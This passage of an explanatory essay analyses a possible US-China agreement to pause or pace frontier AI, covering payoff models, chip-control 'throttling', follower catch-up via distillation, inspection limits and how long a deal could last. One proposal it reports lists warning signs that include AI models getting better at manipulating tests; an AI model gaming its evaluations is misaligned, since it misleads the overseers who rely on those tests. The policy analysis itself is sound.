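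The numbers are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The table is more useful for showing which assumptions matter, such as the danger when only one country carries on. If that danger were above 34 percent instead of 20, cheating would be worth less than the joint pause even if it were never detected.

If both governments believed that advanced AI was dangerous enough, each would want to pause if it was confident that the other would too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes earlier work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young that sees the AI race in this way, as a "trust dilemma". A deal to pause is easier to keep in a trust dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country would want to race even if the other paused. But each country might still race out of fear that the other will. Which dilemma the two countries face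 therefore depends partly on how dangerous AI is, and on whether both governments recognise the danger.

### Second place and the threat of throttling

The equal payoffs in the table hide a problem. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Lawfare, 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal, because the threat gives Beijing a reason to take part. They had already called for collaboration in March 2025, in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*.

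China has reason to object to a joint pause, because the leader would keep its lead for as long as the pause lasted, while continued racing gives China some chance of catching up. Mark Beall, an American who discussed AI with Party advisers in Beijing, found that citing Cold War precedents can make the problem worse. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls that when he mentioned how long Washington and Moscow had taken to build towards nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis, his counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

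If a deal could give China less than half of the control, Gan's payoffs allow a rough estimate of the smallest share it would accept. This calculation is not Gan's, and it ignores the cost of inspections. With his risk figures, China would prefer a deal to a race as long as it got at least 8 percent of the control. It would demand more if it thought a catastrophe was less likely. For example, if it put the chance at 5 percent in a race and 1 percent under a deal, it would demand about 32 percent.

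Throttling would work by making the race less attractive to China. If it cut China's expected share of control in a race from a half to a quarter, even a Chinese government that saw little danger would accept a deal giving it about 8 percent. The obvious way to throttle China is to restrict its access to chips and computing power, although a government could also restrict other trade.

The threat works only if Washington would lift or withhold the restrictions in return for a Chinese slowdown. Amodei instead wants to keep the export controls while coordinating with China. Controls that stay in place whatever Beijing does may slow China down, but they give it no reason to sign an agreement. Goldstein and Salib's plan is better for bargaining, provided Beijing believes both the threat and the promise to withdraw it.

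Beijing has reasons to doubt the threat. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how both countries escalated their restrictions in 2025 and then negotiated to remove them. By the end of that year, the Trump administration was holding back new export controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, because it feared upsetting the truce. China can also retaliate. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, Washington's aims in the trade talks included access to Chinese critical minerals and magnets and an end to China's boycott of American soybeans.

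The United States tightened chip controls in November 2026, which makes the threat more believable. But it did so without asking for a slowdown, so China might not believe that slowing down would get the controls lifted.

China may also value American chips less than Washington assumes. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) claims that China didn't want the chips the administration had agreed to sell it. Charles Sun's *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (2026) argues that tighter controls strengthen the incentives behind Chinese AI by deepening the shortage that Chinese companies are trying to overcome. Both points weaken the threat in the long run, but China still has only about a tenth of America's computing power, so in the short run it has a lot to gain from access to more.

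### If the leader slows, the follower may slow too

Leavy's warning assumes that China would keep its pace if American companies slowed down. An analysis from late September disputes this. ChinaTechNews' *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises it without naming its author. The analysis compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who has to slow down when the boat does. The link between them is distillation, which Chinese companies rely on because they lack computing power, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Helen Toner made an earlier version of the argument in Foreign Affairs. CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* summarises her view that Chinese language models rely heavily on American research and technology.

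The fairly steady gap between Chinese and American models fits the comparison of China to a water skier towed by an American boat, since Chinese developers seem to have sped up when American ones did. But the steady gap could have other causes, such as both countries buying more chips and reading the same research. And unlike a water skier, a Chinese company could overtake the Americans by continuing its own research after they stopped.

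Gan puts this in mathematical form. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying slows down as the gap closes because less remains to copy. Let *u* be the progress from copying divided by the progress from the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If both had been moving at the same speed, the time the follower needs to catch up is its original lag multiplied by

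(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

If copying contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, *u* is 4 and the multiplier is about 2. A leader six months ahead could then stop for about a year before losing first place, compared with six months if the follower copied nothing.

In Gan's main example, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. Nobody has measured this share. Gan calculated what it would have to be to produce a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, figures he took from the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. His model shows what follows if China depends heavily on American progress, but it isn't evidence that China does.

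If the dependence is that strong, an American slowdown would not necessarily benefit China. In the same example, the leader could stay ahead by spending only about 0.9 percent of its computing power on improving its models, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the leader spent 0.5 percent, the follower could overtake it after about 20 months.

Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, thinks the United States can slow down without losing its lead. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's speed and still have computing power left for safety work. He also thinks copying makes America's present lead much less secure, because China could erase it overnight by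 stealing a model's weights. A slowdown would give companies time to improve their security.

The follower argument is a reasonable answer to Leavy if the slowdown lasts about a year. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, and a joint pause cuts it to 27 percent. But in the simulation, China overtakes a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months, so a longer pause needs China's agreement.

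For these results, Gan also assumes that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either reaches the most advanced stage. When Gan drops that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 79 percent even after a two-year joint pause.

### What inspectors would have to check

What inspectors would need to see depends on what the agreement limits.

| Limit | What inspectors would need to see | A way to cheat |
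|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Chip deliveries and data centres | Smuggle chips or rent computers abroad |
| Size of training runs | Records of what the chips computed | Split a large run between sites |
| Abilities of models | The models themselves, including unreleased ones | Hide the strongest model |
| AI's share of AI research | How laboratories use their own models | Disguise research as work for customers |

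Large training runs should be the easiest to find. Roughly estimated, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about a month to complete 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The chips would need roughly 14 megawatts, which a government could hide at an ordinary industrial site. A run 50 times larger would keep 100,000 of these chips busy for five months and need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellite images and electricity records would have a good chance of revealing it.

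A limit on training runs would therefore cover the largest projects but miss smaller ones. The hidden site could train a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in under two weeks. It could also test new methods or distil a stronger model.

A limit on recursive self-improvement, Amodei's main worry, would be even harder to verify. The same chips can answer customers' questions and, hours later, run AI systems that do AI research. Inspectors could not detect that change by counting chips, so they would have to see what the chips were doing.

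Gan describes a detailed inspection scheme from Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and pause from 2035 to 2040. Each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and all training takes place in audited clusters. The scheme covers the first two limits in the table well, as long as nobody hides a data centre. It would also require each country to make its research transparent to its main rival.

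Inspectors who can confirm that a laboratory isn't training a new model may also learn how it trained the last one. Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets lost through it, so it probably makes a deal look easier to reach than it is.

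In the Carnegie interview, Scott Singer called the science of verification "nascent" and said it was not yet clear what is technically possible. METR's investigation inside OpenAI showed that outsiders can learn a great deal from a company that cooperates, but it offers little guidance on inspecting a foreign company that wants to hide something. A treaty in 2027 could probably rely on counting chips and watching large data centres, but there is not yet a proven way to show that a laboratory has stopped using AI to improve AI.

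### How long an agreement could last

A pause also gets harder to police over time. Computing power keeps growing while the models stay the same, so a country that starts cheating later can catch up faster, and inspectors have less time to notice. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch the leader if it starts cheating when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. After almost 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to either country.

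That is about as long as the "year or two" Amodei wants. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it would make an agreement impossible from the start. If both countries also committed to the same amount of safety research, and inspectors confirmed it, the agreement could last more than 25 months.

Keeping chips from China makes an agreement easier to police. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so inspectors have much less time to catch it cheating. But chip controls also keep China in second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect it to reject. Washington could perhaps offer China chips gradually, in audited data centres, as inspectors gained experience.

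### Who would move first

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the proposal is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. If the follower argument is right, this plan is less risky, since the United States might keep its lead through a short pause.

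Anthropic has made a much smaller first move. In his November essay, Amodei promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

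In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls the promise almost too small to discuss. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. He now thinks 85 is closer, and that the driver needs to stop. The waits would add only 84 days over six generations of models. The delay to pretraining is more substantial, but neither step is likely to persuade Beijing that American companies have given up much.

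In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Shlomit Wagman proposes a deal that wouldn't require either country to slow down immediately. Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and a former chair of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority. Under her proposal, the two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in the AI research that AI does by itself, models getting better at manipulating tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If these signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work. She accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and to carry serious enough consequences that keeping the agreement makes sense.

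An agreement to slow down only when warning signs appear would be easier to accept than a permanent limit on the pace of development, because neither country gives up anything until the danger is visible. It would also suit a Chinese government that thinks the danger is remote and so expects to slow down later, if ever. But the most important warning signs would appear inside laboratories, where a government could hide them or dispute their meaning. Of the three signs, a jump in computing power is the only one outsiders might detect without access to the laboratories.

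Neither government has shown much interest in a joint slowdown. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argued that a deal required mutual self-interest rather than mutual trust, but that key groups might ignore pacing until at least one of the governments treated it as a priority or a possibility. In Singapore, Bhagyashree Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that global cooperation was unlikely before major incidents occurred. Singer likewise thought China's position might change once its companies saw more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Governments that had already agreed on warning signs and inspections could respond to a major incident much faster than those that still had to negotiate them.
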